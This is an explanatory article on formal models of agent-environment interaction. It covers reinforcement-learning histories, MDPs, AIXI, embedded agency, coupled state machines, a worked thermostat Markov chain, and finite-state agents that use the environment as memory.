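# Modelling agent-environment interaction when outputs feed back into later inputs

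## Agents, environments and the loop between them

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on and takes information from. The two form a loop because the agent's actions change the environment, which then supplies the agent's next input. Most mathematical models of this loop come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical score of how well it is doing. Others come from agent foundations, a smaller field that studies what it means for a system to pursue a goal.

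A thermostat in a room is about the simplest case. Every minute it reads the air temperature and sets a heater to on or off, so each setting affects the next reading. The thermostat is the agent, and the room, heater, windows and weather outside are the environment. Each setting is an *action*, and each reading is a *percept*, the general word for everything an agent receives in one step. The *history* is the record of both so far (on, 17 degrees, on, 18 degrees, and so on). The thermostat's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment is also modelled as a rule, which gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that control theory uses the same scheme but calls the agent a "controller" and the environment a "plant".

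An agent can be far more complex than a thermostat. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose percepts come from cameras and other sensors, and whose history is all the data it has ever sent or received. An agent's behaviour can also change over time under a single policy, because a policy is a rule from histories to actions. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up will behave differently in March than it did in January, but the same policy covers both months because the March history includes the January readings. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about standard learning algorithms, each of which follows a single policy even as its behaviour changes with learning.

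Put a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together and every possible history has a definite probability. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write it as a product:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the action at step $i$, $e_i$ is the percept that follows it, and $h_{<i}$ is the history before step $i$. The factor $\pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_i$ after that history, and $\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$ is the probability that the environment then returns $e_i$.

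Suppose the thermostat reads only "cold" or "warm", and its policy is to heat at the first step and after every "cold". One minute of heating leaves the reading at "cold" with probability 0.4, and a second minute brings it to "warm" with probability 0.9. The history "on, cold, on, warm" then has probability 1 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.36, where the two 1s are the policy's probabilities of heating. If a worn relay fails to close one time in ten, each of those drops to 0.9, and the probability of the history drops to about 0.29.

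The environment factors contain the feedback. The 0.9 in the example is that high because the heater also ran the minute before, so an earlier output of the agent affects a later input. Later actions never appear in these factors, because a percept cannot depend on what the agent has yet to do. The policy $\pi$ does not appear in them either. The room responds to the switching that took place, not to what the thermostat would have done on a warmer day. Leaving out the policy is clearly right for a room, but less clearly right for an environment that contains somebody good at predicting the agent.

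Kim and Lee start the interaction with an action, while Legg and Hutter start it with a percept. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, treats the two conventions as logically equivalent but prefers to start with a percept because most real systems have some initial configuration for the agent to react to.

### Environments with a state

A rule that takes the whole history as its input is very general and very hard to learn, since a growing history never repeats. Much of reinforcement learning therefore works with a narrower class, the *Markov decision process* or MDP. Write $o$ for the observation, meaning the percept without any reward it may carry. An environment is an MDP if the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action:

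$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}\,a_t)$$

The last observation then holds everything in the past that bears on the future, which is why people call it the *state*. Most Atari games fit, Leike notes, once four successive frames count as one percept. (A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.)

The room does not fit. Take two evenings on which the thermostat reads 19 degrees. On one of them the heating has run all day and the brick walls are warm; on the other it has only just come on. The same reading and the same action lead to different readings a minute later. What is missing is the temperature of the walls, and a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, has a place for it. The environment has a state $s$ that the agent does not see. The old state and the action fix the probabilities of the new state, and the new state fixes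 the probabilities of the percept. To get the probability of a run of percepts, given the actions, one sums over all the hidden paths that could have produced it:

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_t}\; \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu'(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)\;\nu''(e_k \mid s_k)$$

The double bar marks the actions as supplied from outside, so that the environment assigns them no probability of its own.

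Assuming a hidden state does not limit which environments can be modelled because, as Leike observes, any environment is a POMDP if its state is the entire history. The model becomes restrictive when the states must be few or visible. Majeed does not start from finite-state MDPs because they exclude environments that drift over time or in which actions taken long ago still matter. Leike also objects that a learning agent is not Markov, because its next action depends on much more than its last percept. An environment that contains a second such agent is therefore generally not an MDP either.

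### Reward, value and utility

To make some histories better than others, reinforcement learning uses a *reward signal*, a number that arrives as part of each percept. Legg and Hutter give an example with three possible percepts: cold with reward 0.0, warm with reward 1.0, and hot with reward 0.3. They argue that one cannot assume an agent understands language (explaining a task to a dog or a cat doesn't work), whereas a number for how good the current situation is presupposes almost nothing. In one sense the agent's goal is then always to collect reward, though what it has to do to collect it can be anything.

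In a simple repeated game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With fair coins, a guess of 1 is right half the time and guesses of 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. This environment is passive because the guesses don't affect how the coins land. In a reactive environment, such as a room with a thermostat, an action can be worth taking for its effect on later percepts, as when the thermostat heats early to warm the walls.

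Once rewards are spread over time, somebody has to decide how to add them up. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning about 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 per step from there on. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer draws level at step 640 and leads for good. Which is the better agent depends on how much the distant future counts, and over an unending run the plain totals both grow without limit anyway. The usual remedy is *discounting*: a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it lies ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead. The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on:

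$$V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right]$$

The expectation averages over future histories, weighting each by its probability under the product formula. The factor $1-\gamma$ serves only to keep the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards are in that range. At the start, the first of the two agents just described has a value of 0.9 under either discount factor, while the second has a value of about 0.21 with $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 0.94 with $\gamma = 0.999$. The modeller's choice of $\gamma$ therefore determines which agent ranks higher. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value.

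A *utility function* is the more general device. It scores histories directly (or other objects, such as states of the world), and the agent need never receive the score. Everitt and colleagues give each finite history $h_{1:t}$ a score $u(h_{1:t})$ between 0 and 1 and let the utility of an infinite history be the discounted sum

$$U(h_{1:\infty}) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,u(h_{1:t})$$

If the score of a history is its last reward, $u(h_{1:t}) = r_t$, the sum becomes the discounted sum of rewards, and the agent that maximises expected utility is the ordinary reward maximiser. Reward is thus one choice of $u$ among many. Another choice could subtract an amount for each minute the heater runs, which depends on the agent's actions and does not appear in the thermometer readings. Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and give a history a higher score the lower the probability they assigned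 to it.

In principle, the extra generality adds less than it may seem to. Given any such $u$, a designer could build a device that observes the whole history, computes the score and sends it to the agent as a reward, and the same policies would be optimal. But the device's reports must stay accurate, and they are one more input that the agent's actions might affect. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, concede that the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and gives out reward, but they treat it as part of the environment for convenience.

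A general framework can also include goals that no policy pursues best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an example in which the agent has one button. The first press gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it comes at step $t$, nothing else is rewarded, and there is no discounting. A press at step 2 earns 0.5 and a press at step 10 earns 0.9, so waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists in their setting if the utility function is *continuous*, which means roughly that after a long enough history, later events can change the utility only a little. Discounting bounded rewards guarantees this.

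### AIXI

This leaves open what an agent should do when it does not know which environment it is in. The best-known theoretical answer is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment at once, meaning every rule $\nu$ that a computer program could implement. Each gets a starting weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler environments get more weight and each additional bit halves it. The weighted sum $\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$ is a Bayesian mixture. After each percept, the environments that gave that percept a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward in this mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that no agent collects more reward on average over all environments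 with these weights, although AIXI does not collect the most in every environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can run it, and the general-purpose approximations need computing power that grows very fast for small gains.

Even the ideal agent can fail because its actions affect what it later perceives. Leike shows that such an agent learns to estimate correctly the value of the policy it is following, but not necessarily the value of actions it never takes, since it never sees their results. Its prior weights can therefore do lasting damage. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that some choices of weights make AIXI follow a mediocre policy forever, as long as that policy yields enough reward. More data would correct a passive observer's bad prior, but this agent's own actions determine which data it receives.

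### Alexei and Emmy

Every model so far separates the agent from the environment, with only actions and percepts passing between them. Such an agent is *dualistic*. AIXI is the extreme case, because it considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of those environments can contain it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not think the game is running his mind.

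*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this player Alexei. For Alexei, the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels, and his task is to find the presses that lead to the most reward. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

Emmy is an *embedded* agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she acts on. No fixed boundary marks where her inputs and outputs begin, and if the world contains a copy of her, it is unclear which outputs are hers. She is smaller than her world and cannot store one complete hypothesis about it, let alone all of them. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so things in the world can alter her, and she can alter herself, for better or worse.

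Alexei has an advantage because the product formula keeps $\nu$ separate from his policy. $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after *any* action, including actions that his policy rules out, so he can look up what would have happened had he acted differently. Emmy's action is one more fact about the world. If she works only with probabilities over the world as a whole, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action $A$, then $P(A) = 0$ and the probability of an outcome given $A$ is $0/0$, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant regard working out what would have happened had she taken $A$ as an open problem.

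Leike considers the dualistic model accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games, but often false for agents in the real world. Strictly speaking, a thermostat on a wall is in Emmy's position, since a lamp below it can heat its casing and a power cut can stop it. Treating the thermostat as dualistic does no harm because such events are rare and it has no means of causing them, though a robot with hands and a network connection might.

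Formal models of the loop differ mainly in what the agent's outputs can affect, what the environment can do to the agent, and what the goal is defined over. The outputs may affect nothing the agent later observes, or they may affect its surroundings, or also its sensor and its own wiring. In dualistic models the environment can only send the agent percepts, whereas in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) the agent is an automaton that the environment itself computes. The goal may be defined over the reward that arrives, the history of actions and percepts, or the state of the world. For example, a thermostat with a candle under its sensor may read 20 degrees while the house is freezing, but it has failed only if its goal was defined over the temperature of the house.

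## Agent and environment as two coupled state machines

In the product formula, each side's output depends on the whole history at every step, but a real thermostat's only record of the past is the position of its switch. In a POMDP, the hidden state is already a compact summary of the environment's past. If the agent has a state too, both sides are the same kind of object, and the loop is a pair of machines, each taking the other's output as its input.

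*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction* (Beer, 1995) models an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems, each with a state and a rule for how that state changes. Beer held that their interaction is in general "jointly responsible for the agent's behavior". *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses one such pair, in which a genetic algorithm had evolved the "nervous system" of a simulated agent to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The analysis covers the coupled brain, body and environment as a whole, as well as the individual neurons.

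Also in 1995, Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* used a version with discrete steps. It defines an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, where each action maps states to states. For example, a corridor with five offices has the states 0 to 4 and three actions: go up one, go down one, or stay. Going down from 0 leaves the robot at 0, so a robot that always goes down ends up at 0 wherever it starts. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) traces the approach to Rosenschein and Kaelbling, who in the 1980s modelled both agent and environment as finite state machines and programmed a real robot on that basis.

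Horswill's robot Polly, which gave tours of the AI laboratory at MIT, illustrates what "jointly responsible" means. To steer towards free floor, Polly traced each column of its camera image upwards from the bottom until it reached some texture, then turned to the side where the untextured region was taller. If the floor is flat and plain, and the obstacles stand on it and have texture, this method steers the robot the same way as a depth map computed from two cameras, with less computing. The method fails on a patterned carpet, so Polly's good steering is a property of the robot and the floor together.

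### Wiring the machines together

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, build both sides out of *Moore machines*, which E. F. Moore introduced in 1956. A Moore machine has a finite set of states $S$, one of which is the start state, a finite set of inputs $\Sigma$, a finite set of outputs $\Lambda$, and two functions:

$$T: S \times \Sigma \to S, \qquad G: S \to \Lambda$$

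$T$ maps the current state and the input to the next state, and $G$ gives the output for each state. A *Mealy machine* differs only in its output function, $G: S \times \Sigma \to \Lambda$, so its output can depend on the input that has just arrived. For example, a thermostat is a Mealy machine if it closes its relay in the same step that it reads "cold", and a Moore machine if it changes its switch in that step but starts heating in the next.

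Mealy and Moore machines can do the same things. To turn a Mealy machine into a Moore machine, one splits each state into copies, one for each output that can accompany it. This adds states, but the state alone then determines the output. The choice still matters in a loop, because if both sides are Mealy machines, each output can depend on the other side's output in the same step, and neither can be computed first. Two Moore machines avoid this problem because their states already determine both outputs when the step begins.

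Zimmermann and colleagues model the agent and environment as two Moore machines that never stop, with each machine's output at step $i$ becoming the other's input at step $i+1$. They contrast this with Hutter's model, in which two Turing machines take turns, each pausing while the other computes. An agent in Hutter's model cannot tell whether a percept took a second or a billion years to produce. In the Moore machine model, an agent that needs ten steps to work something out keeps emitting output during that time, and the environment keeps reacting to it. Finding the same action faster therefore counts as an improvement, which the turn-taking model cannot represent.

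So far everything is deterministic, and rooms are not. The remedy is to replace the environment's update $T$ by a probability distribution $P_E(e' \mid e, a)$ over its next state $e'$, given its current state $e$ and the input $a$. One can do the same for the agent, with states $x$ and distribution $P_X$. Coupled, the two give

$$P(e', x' \mid e, x) = P_E\big(e' \mid e,\, G_X(x)\big)\; P_X\big(x' \mid x,\, G_E(e)\big)$$

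where $G_X$ and $G_E$ are the two output functions. If the agent is deterministic, the second factor is 1 for a single $x'$ and 0 for all others. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, has the same factorisation for general state spaces and calls the output functions ports.

The right-hand side contains only the current pair of states, with no history or outside input, so the pairs form a closed *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. More generally, Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022) write in *An Enactivist-Inspired Mathematical Model of Cognition* that coupling two such systems produces a third, by an operation akin to a direct product. An environment with $m$ states and an agent with $n$ states give a chain with $mn$ states. Once the current pair is known, the two updates within a step are independent, so any dependence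 between the machines has to build up over several steps.

### A thermostat and a room

Let the room be either hot or cold. If the heater is on now, the room is hot at the next step with probability 0.9, and if the heater is off, with probability 0.2. The heater is on at the next step exactly when the room is cold now. Both machines are Moore machines whose output is simply their state, and the chain has four states. Its transition matrix gives the probability of each next pair (columns) from each current pair (rows):

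| Now | hot, on | hot, off | cold, on | cold, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, on | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| hot, off | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| cold, on | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| cold, off | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The zeros come from the thermostat, which always sets the heater to off after a hot room and on after a cold one. The "on" columns are therefore zero in the top two rows, and the "off" columns are zero in the bottom two.

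Let $p_1, \dots, p_4$ be the long-run share of steps that the chain spends in each pair, in the order of the table. The share of a pair must equal the share of steps that lead into it, which gives one equation per column:

$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= 0.9\,p_3 + 0.2\,p_4 \\
p_2 &= 0.9\,p_1 + 0.2\,p_2 \\
p_3 &= 0.1\,p_3 + 0.8\,p_4 \\
p_4 &= 0.1\,p_1 + 0.8\,p_2
\end{aligned}$$

The equation for $p_2$ gives $p_2 = \tfrac{9}{8}p_1$. Substituting this into the equation for $p_4$ gives $p_4 = 0.1p_1 + 0.9p_1 = p_1$, and the equation for $p_3$ then gives $p_3 = \tfrac{8}{9}p_1$. The shares must add up to 1, so $p_1 = 72/289$, $p_2 = 81/289$, $p_3 = 64/289$ and $p_4 = 72/289$. The room is hot for $p_1 + p_2 = 153/289 = 9/17$ of the time, or about 53%. The heater is on for $p_1 + p_3 = 136/289 = 8/17$ of the time.

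Now take out the thermostat and let a biased coin switch the heater, so that it is on with probability 8/17 at every step whatever the room is doing. The room is then hot with probability

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{17} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{9}{17} = \tfrac{9}{17}$$

which is the same as before. The coin also reproduces all four pair frequencies (hot and on is again 72/289, for instance). Even the chance that a hot room follows directly on a hot room is 9/17 in both cases. Somebody with a pile of snapshots of the room and the heater, or with a list of how often each reading came right after each other reading, could not tell the thermostat from the coin.

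The difference appears two steps apart, because an effect takes two steps to go from the room to the switch and back to the room. In the loop, a hot room now means the heater is off at the next step, so the room is hot at the step after that with probability only 0.2. After a cold room, that probability is 0.9. With the coin, it is 9/17 in both cases, because the coin doesn't depend on the room. In the loop, the chance of a hot room four steps after a hot one is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.76$, since the thermostat has by then responded to the result of its first correction. The feedback changes the correlations over time but not the averages.

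### Which behaviours a finite machine can produce

Two states are enough for the thermostat. More states allow more elaborate behaviour, and Zimmermann and colleagues ran a small simulation to measure how much the extra states help. They sampled 500 random environments with five states each, and 100,000 random agents of each size. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score that any agent in the family gets there. For each size, they looked for the agent whose largest loss over all the environments was smallest. That loss fell as the agents grew from two states towards eight, though each additional state eventually helped less.

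Some behaviours are out of reach for any finite number of states. Vardhan (2026), in *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post written during a fellowship at the agent foundations group Dovetail, works out which ones. A *finite-state reactive agent* is a deterministic Mealy machine that emits exactly one action for each observation. ("Reactive" here means that it answers each input at once and has nothing to do with reactive environments.) A deterministic behaviour is a function $f$ that takes any finite string of observations to a string of actions. Vardhan proves that some finite-state reactive agent computes $f$ if and only if $f$ meets three conditions:

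- It is *length-preserving*: $n$ observations lead to $n$ actions.
- It is *causal*: further observations add actions at the end of the string and never change the earlier ones.
- It has *finite memory*, meaning that it distinguishes only finitely many pasts.

To make the last condition exact, write $uw$ for the observations $u$ followed by the observations $w$, and let $f_u(w)$ be the actions that $f$ adds as $w$ arrives after $u$, so that $f(uw) = f(u)\,f_u(w)$. Two pasts $u$ and $v$ are indistinguishable if $f_u = f_v$, meaning that every continuation adds the same actions after $u$ as after $v$. The comparison must leave out the actions already taken, because otherwise pasts of different lengths could never be indistinguishable.

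Every such machine meets the conditions. It emits one action per observation and cannot take an action back. If two pasts leave it in the same state, it responds in the same way to whatever observations follow, so a machine with $n$ states can distinguish at most $n$ pasts.

For the converse, we build the machine from $f$. Its states are the groups of mutually indistinguishable pasts, of which there are finitely many, and it starts in the group containing the empty string. When it is in the group of $u$ and observes $o$, it emits $f_u(o)$, which is a single action because $f$ is length-preserving and causal, and moves to the group of $uo$. This rule doesn't depend on which member of the group we use. If $f_u = f_v$, then $u$ and $v$ lead to the same action on $o$ and the same outputs on every longer continuation that begins with $o$, so $uo$ and $vo$ are in the same group. Induction on the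 input length then shows that the machine computes $f$. This argument is the counterpart, for machines with outputs, of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which characterises the sets of strings a finite automaton can recognise.

The number of states an agent needs depends on how many pasts it must distinguish, however long those pasts are. Suppose an agent reads a binary number digit by digit and, after each digit, outputs the remainder when the number read so far is divided by 3. If the current remainder is $r$ and the next digit is $b$, the new remainder is $(2r + b) \bmod 3$. For the input 101, the numbers read so far are 1, 2 and 5, so the outputs are 1, 2 and 2. The agent needs only three states, one for each possible remainder, even if the number has a million digits.

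Vardhan's counterexample is an agent that should signal whenever the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square. The rule is length-preserving, causal and easy to compute by hand. Suppose the agent has seen either three 1s or five. One more 1 brings the count to 4 or 6, and the agent should signal only at 4, so it has to distinguish the two pasts. The same argument works for any two counts $i < j$. Choose $N$ large enough that $N^2 \geq i$ and the gap to the next square, $2N + 1$, is greater than $j - i$. After $N^2 - i$ more 1s, the smaller count has reached $N^2$ while the larger one lies strictly between two squares. The agent therefore needs a different state for every count, so no finite set of states is enough.

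### What an agent may do and what it does

Designers usually start from a rule about what the agent may do rather than a complete function $f$, and the rule usually leaves some choices open. Vardhan therefore separates a *specification*, which lists the action histories allowed after each observation history, from a *behaviour*, which is what a given machine does. Suppose a thermostat must turn the heater on after every cold reading and may turn it on or off after a hot one. After two hot readings, this specification allows four action histories (on-on, on-off, off-on and off-off), but a given deterministic thermostat produces only one of them.

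Vardhan defines three levels at which a set of machines can cover a specification. The set *weakly enforces* the specification if, after every observation history for which something is allowed, at least one machine in the set has done something allowed. It *strongly enforces* the specification if every allowed action history comes from some machine in the set. It *realizes* the specification if, in addition, no machine in the set ever does anything forbidden.

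The thermostat that heats exactly when the room is cold weakly enforces the rule on its own, but it doesn't strongly enforce it because it never heats after a hot reading. The set of all finite machines that obey the rule realizes it because, for any allowed action history, some finite machine follows that history as long as the readings match and otherwise heats when it is cold. If a machine that never heats is added, the larger set still strongly enforces the rule but no longer realizes it.

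Both kinds of enforcement let a different machine come to the rescue after each history, and this makes them weaker than they sound. In one of Vardhan's examples there is only one possible observation, a clock tick, and after $n$ ticks the only allowed output is $n - 1$ zeros followed by a 1. For every $n$ there is a finite machine that counts to $n$ and then emits a 1, so the set of all finite machines strongly enforces the specification. No set of them realizes it. Each machine in such a set would have to be right at every length, which means an output of 1 after one tick and of 01 after two, and so it would have to take back its first action. (Vardhan puts the failure down to the memory condition, but causality already rules the function out.)

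In another example, the allowed outputs after $n$ ticks are all strings with $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ ones. A two-state machine that alternates 0 and 1 weakly enforces this. A finite set of machines cannot strongly enforce it, because each machine produces only one string of each length, while the number of allowed strings grows with length, from 252 at length 10 to 184,756 at length 20.

Vardhan's prefix-wise enforceability may be a more useful requirement for an agent that has to act as it goes along. It requires a single machine to choose its early actions so that some allowed continuation remains possible whatever it observes next, provided the specification can still be met.

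### The environment as external memory

A commenter on Vardhan's post objected by asking how a Turing machine differs from a finite automaton in a world that contains something that works like a tape. A Turing machine, the standard model of general computation, consists of a finite automaton (the head) and an endless tape on which the head reads and writes symbols. Vardhan first replied that the observation sequence captures the whole interaction and that the agent has no writable memory outside itself. The commenter then asked whether the agent's actions affect the environment at all. Vardhan answered that the model limits only the agent's *internal* memory. If the environment records the agent's actions and later shows them to the agent, the two together can be arbitrarily powerful.

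The objection is right, as a simple environment shows. A robot with a finite controller stands in an endless corridor with a wall at one end, and a single pebble starts beside it at the wall. The robot moves only when it receives a 1. It walks away from the wall, one cell per 1, until it reaches the pebble. With the next 1 it stays where it is and pushes the pebble one cell further out, and then it walks back to the wall and begins again. If the pebble is $k$ cells out, the round trip uses $k + 1 + k = 2k + 1$ ones, which is the difference between $k^2$ and $(k+1)^2$. The robot is therefore at the wall exactly when the number of ones it has received is a perfect square (0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). It can signal perfect squares by signalling whenever it is at the wall, though its controller needs to remember little more than whether it is on its way out or back.

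This doesn't contradict the theorem. The robot's actions are still a finite-memory function of everything it observes, but its observations now include the wall and the pebble as well as the 1s. The combined response of the robot and corridor to the 1s alone is no longer a finite-memory function. The method depends on a reactive environment, because the pebble has to be where the robot left it, and on an endless corridor. An agent with $n$ states and an environment with $m$ states together form a finite machine with $mn$ states, so a finite environment can extend the agent's memory but cannot make it unlimited.

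Horswill had treated memory as part of the environment from the start. The basic agent in that formalism has no internal state and picks each action from its current sensor readings. To give it a memory, Horswill adds a *register* to the environment, a component that holds one symbol and that the agent can read and overwrite at every step. The mathematics is the same whether the register is inside the robot's casing or on a shelf. In practice, the agent needs a piece of the world that it can sense and control accurately. Horswill's examples are appointment books and the glasses that bartenders position on the bar to keep track of which drink they are mixing and how far they have got.

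Agre and Horswill took this approach nearly to its limit with Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. Some versions of it store no plan and no model of the kitchen. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and each state has exactly one next action. At every tick the program picks some food that is already under way, looks up the action that would advance it, and checks the tools that action needs. If they are clean, it performs the action; otherwise it cleans one of them. In a sample run with orders for an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, Toast started the toast while the butter was melting and set the table while the bread was in the toaster. It didn't have to remember whether it had broken the eggs, because their state was visible. The method fails when food in different states looks the same. For example, a hard-boiled egg looks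 just like a raw one, so a cook with no memory couldn't tell which it was.

In these cases a designer arranged for the world to do the remembering. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, asked whether agents that learn by reinforcement will use the world as memory without anybody setting them up to do so. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees something about the past. Formally, $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if, whenever $o$ occurs at a time $t$, there is an earlier time $t'$ with

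$$\mathbb{P}(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1$$

In their example, a reader named Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. If she sees a folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before.

Their main theorem concerns any history $H$ of two or more observations that include an artifact. It says that there is a sequence $H'$, one observation shorter, that carries just as much information about what the agent will observe next:

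$$I(H'; O_{t+1}) = I(H; O_{t+1})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shortened history therefore predicts the next observation exactly as well as the full one, because the artifact implies the missing observation. This guarantee saves only one observation for each distinct pair of an artifact and the observation it implies, and it requires the implication to be completely certain. It also holds no matter who left the artifact, so by itself it is not about the agent's outputs returning as inputs.

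To measure the effect, Martin and colleagues compare an environment with a copy that has the same observations, actions and rewards but enough added noise that no observation guarantees any other. An agent *externalizes memory* if no agent of the same design and with the same or smaller capacity (number of learnable weights) does as well in the copy. In practice, the experiments tested whether a smaller agent that could see artifacts collected at least as much reward as a larger agent that could not.

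The agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell showed a small patch of faint random noise, and an agent saw its own cell and the eight around it. An agent received a reward of 1 only when it reached the goal, after which it returned to the start. Some agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels in view, with 16 to 576 weights per action. The others used DQN, which estimates these values with a neural network. Each setting had 30 runs.

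Painting the shortest path to the goal on the floor had the clearest effect. Linear agents with fewer than 256 weights per action could not reach the goal without the path, but reached it reliably with one. An agent with 16 weights and a path outperformed one with 64 weights and no path, from which Martin and colleagues conclude that the first agent had moved at most 48 weights' worth of memory per action into the environment. However, that figure comes from comparing an agent that succeeded with one that failed. A painted path is also an unusual form of memory, because it shows where to go, which is information about the goal rather than the agent's own past.

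Martin and colleagues partly addressed this by testing other markings. A path from a random walk, which leads nowhere in particular, let linear agents with 256 weights match agents with 400 weights and no path, and so did a set of geometric landmarks. A path that headed for the goal and then veered off helped linear agents but not DQN. The agents that benefited were evidently doing more than following a line to the goal. But any marking also makes it easier to tell cells apart when the only other clue is faint noise, and an agent that recognises places more easily needs fewer weights whether or not the markings serve as its memory.

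In the experiment most relevant to the feedback loop, the agent left a trail wherever it went, and the trail slowly faded. The agent was not rewarded for leaving a trail or following one. Linear agents did better with the trail at nearly every size, but the test for externalized memory was statistically significant only at 256 weights, with weaker evidence at 400 (significant only at the 0.11 level). The evidence that learning agents pick up this kind of memory unprompted therefore comes from one algorithm at one size. DQN could not learn a good policy with a changing trail. It trains on stored past experience, most of which shows trails that have since faded.

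## When earlier outputs change later inputs

An agent that leaves a trail changes what it will see later. Only some environments allow this. To find out whether a given one does, keep the past fixed except for one action, change that action, and check whether any later observation becomes more or less likely. An environment is *passive* if this never happens:

$$\nu(o_t \mid o_{<t},\, a_{1:t}) = \nu(o_t \mid o_{<t},\, a'_{1:t})$$

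for every step $t$, every possible run of observations $o_{<t}$ and any two action sequences $a$ and $a'$. It is *reactive* if the equation fails even once. By this test, the coin-guessing game is passive and the thermostat's room is reactive. The equation leaves out rewards because a reward often depends directly on the action, so one could not change the action and keep the reward that followed it.

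Legg and Hutter also describe an agent at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting at step $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing earns nothing, but at the next step the agent slides down whatever it does, and sliding at step $k$ earns $2^{-k}$. Resting at steps 1 and 2 earns 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4, more than five times as much. An agent that looks only at the next reward never climbs. In another of their environments, an action earns $2^{-k}$ if it differs from the previous action and nothing otherwise. An agent that keeps one average reward for each action cannot find this pattern, because an action's reward depends on the action before it.

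These two environments expose a gap in the definition. They send only rewards and no observations, so the equation holds trivially and they count as passive. Yet climbing now changes the agent's later rewards. If the agent could see whether it was at the top or the bottom of the slide, the equation would fail, as it should. When the agent receives only rewards, the sensible test is whether an action affects any reward after the one for that action.

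Statisticians make much the same distinction. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, distinguishes Markov decision processes from *contextual bandits*. In both, the agent sees a situation, acts and gets a reward, but the action affects the next situation only in a Markov decision process.

### Learning from data that one's own actions produce

Suppose three people keep a log of the room from the coupled-machine example, which is hot with probability 0.9 after a step of heating and 0.2 after a step without. The first leaves the heater on and gets hot readings 90% of the time, the second leaves it off and gets 20%, and the third uses the thermostat and gets 53%. All three logs are accurate, but each covers only one policy. Standard learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. An agent in a reactive environment breaks this assumption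 just by improving, because its new policy leads to situations that differ from those in the data it collected earlier.

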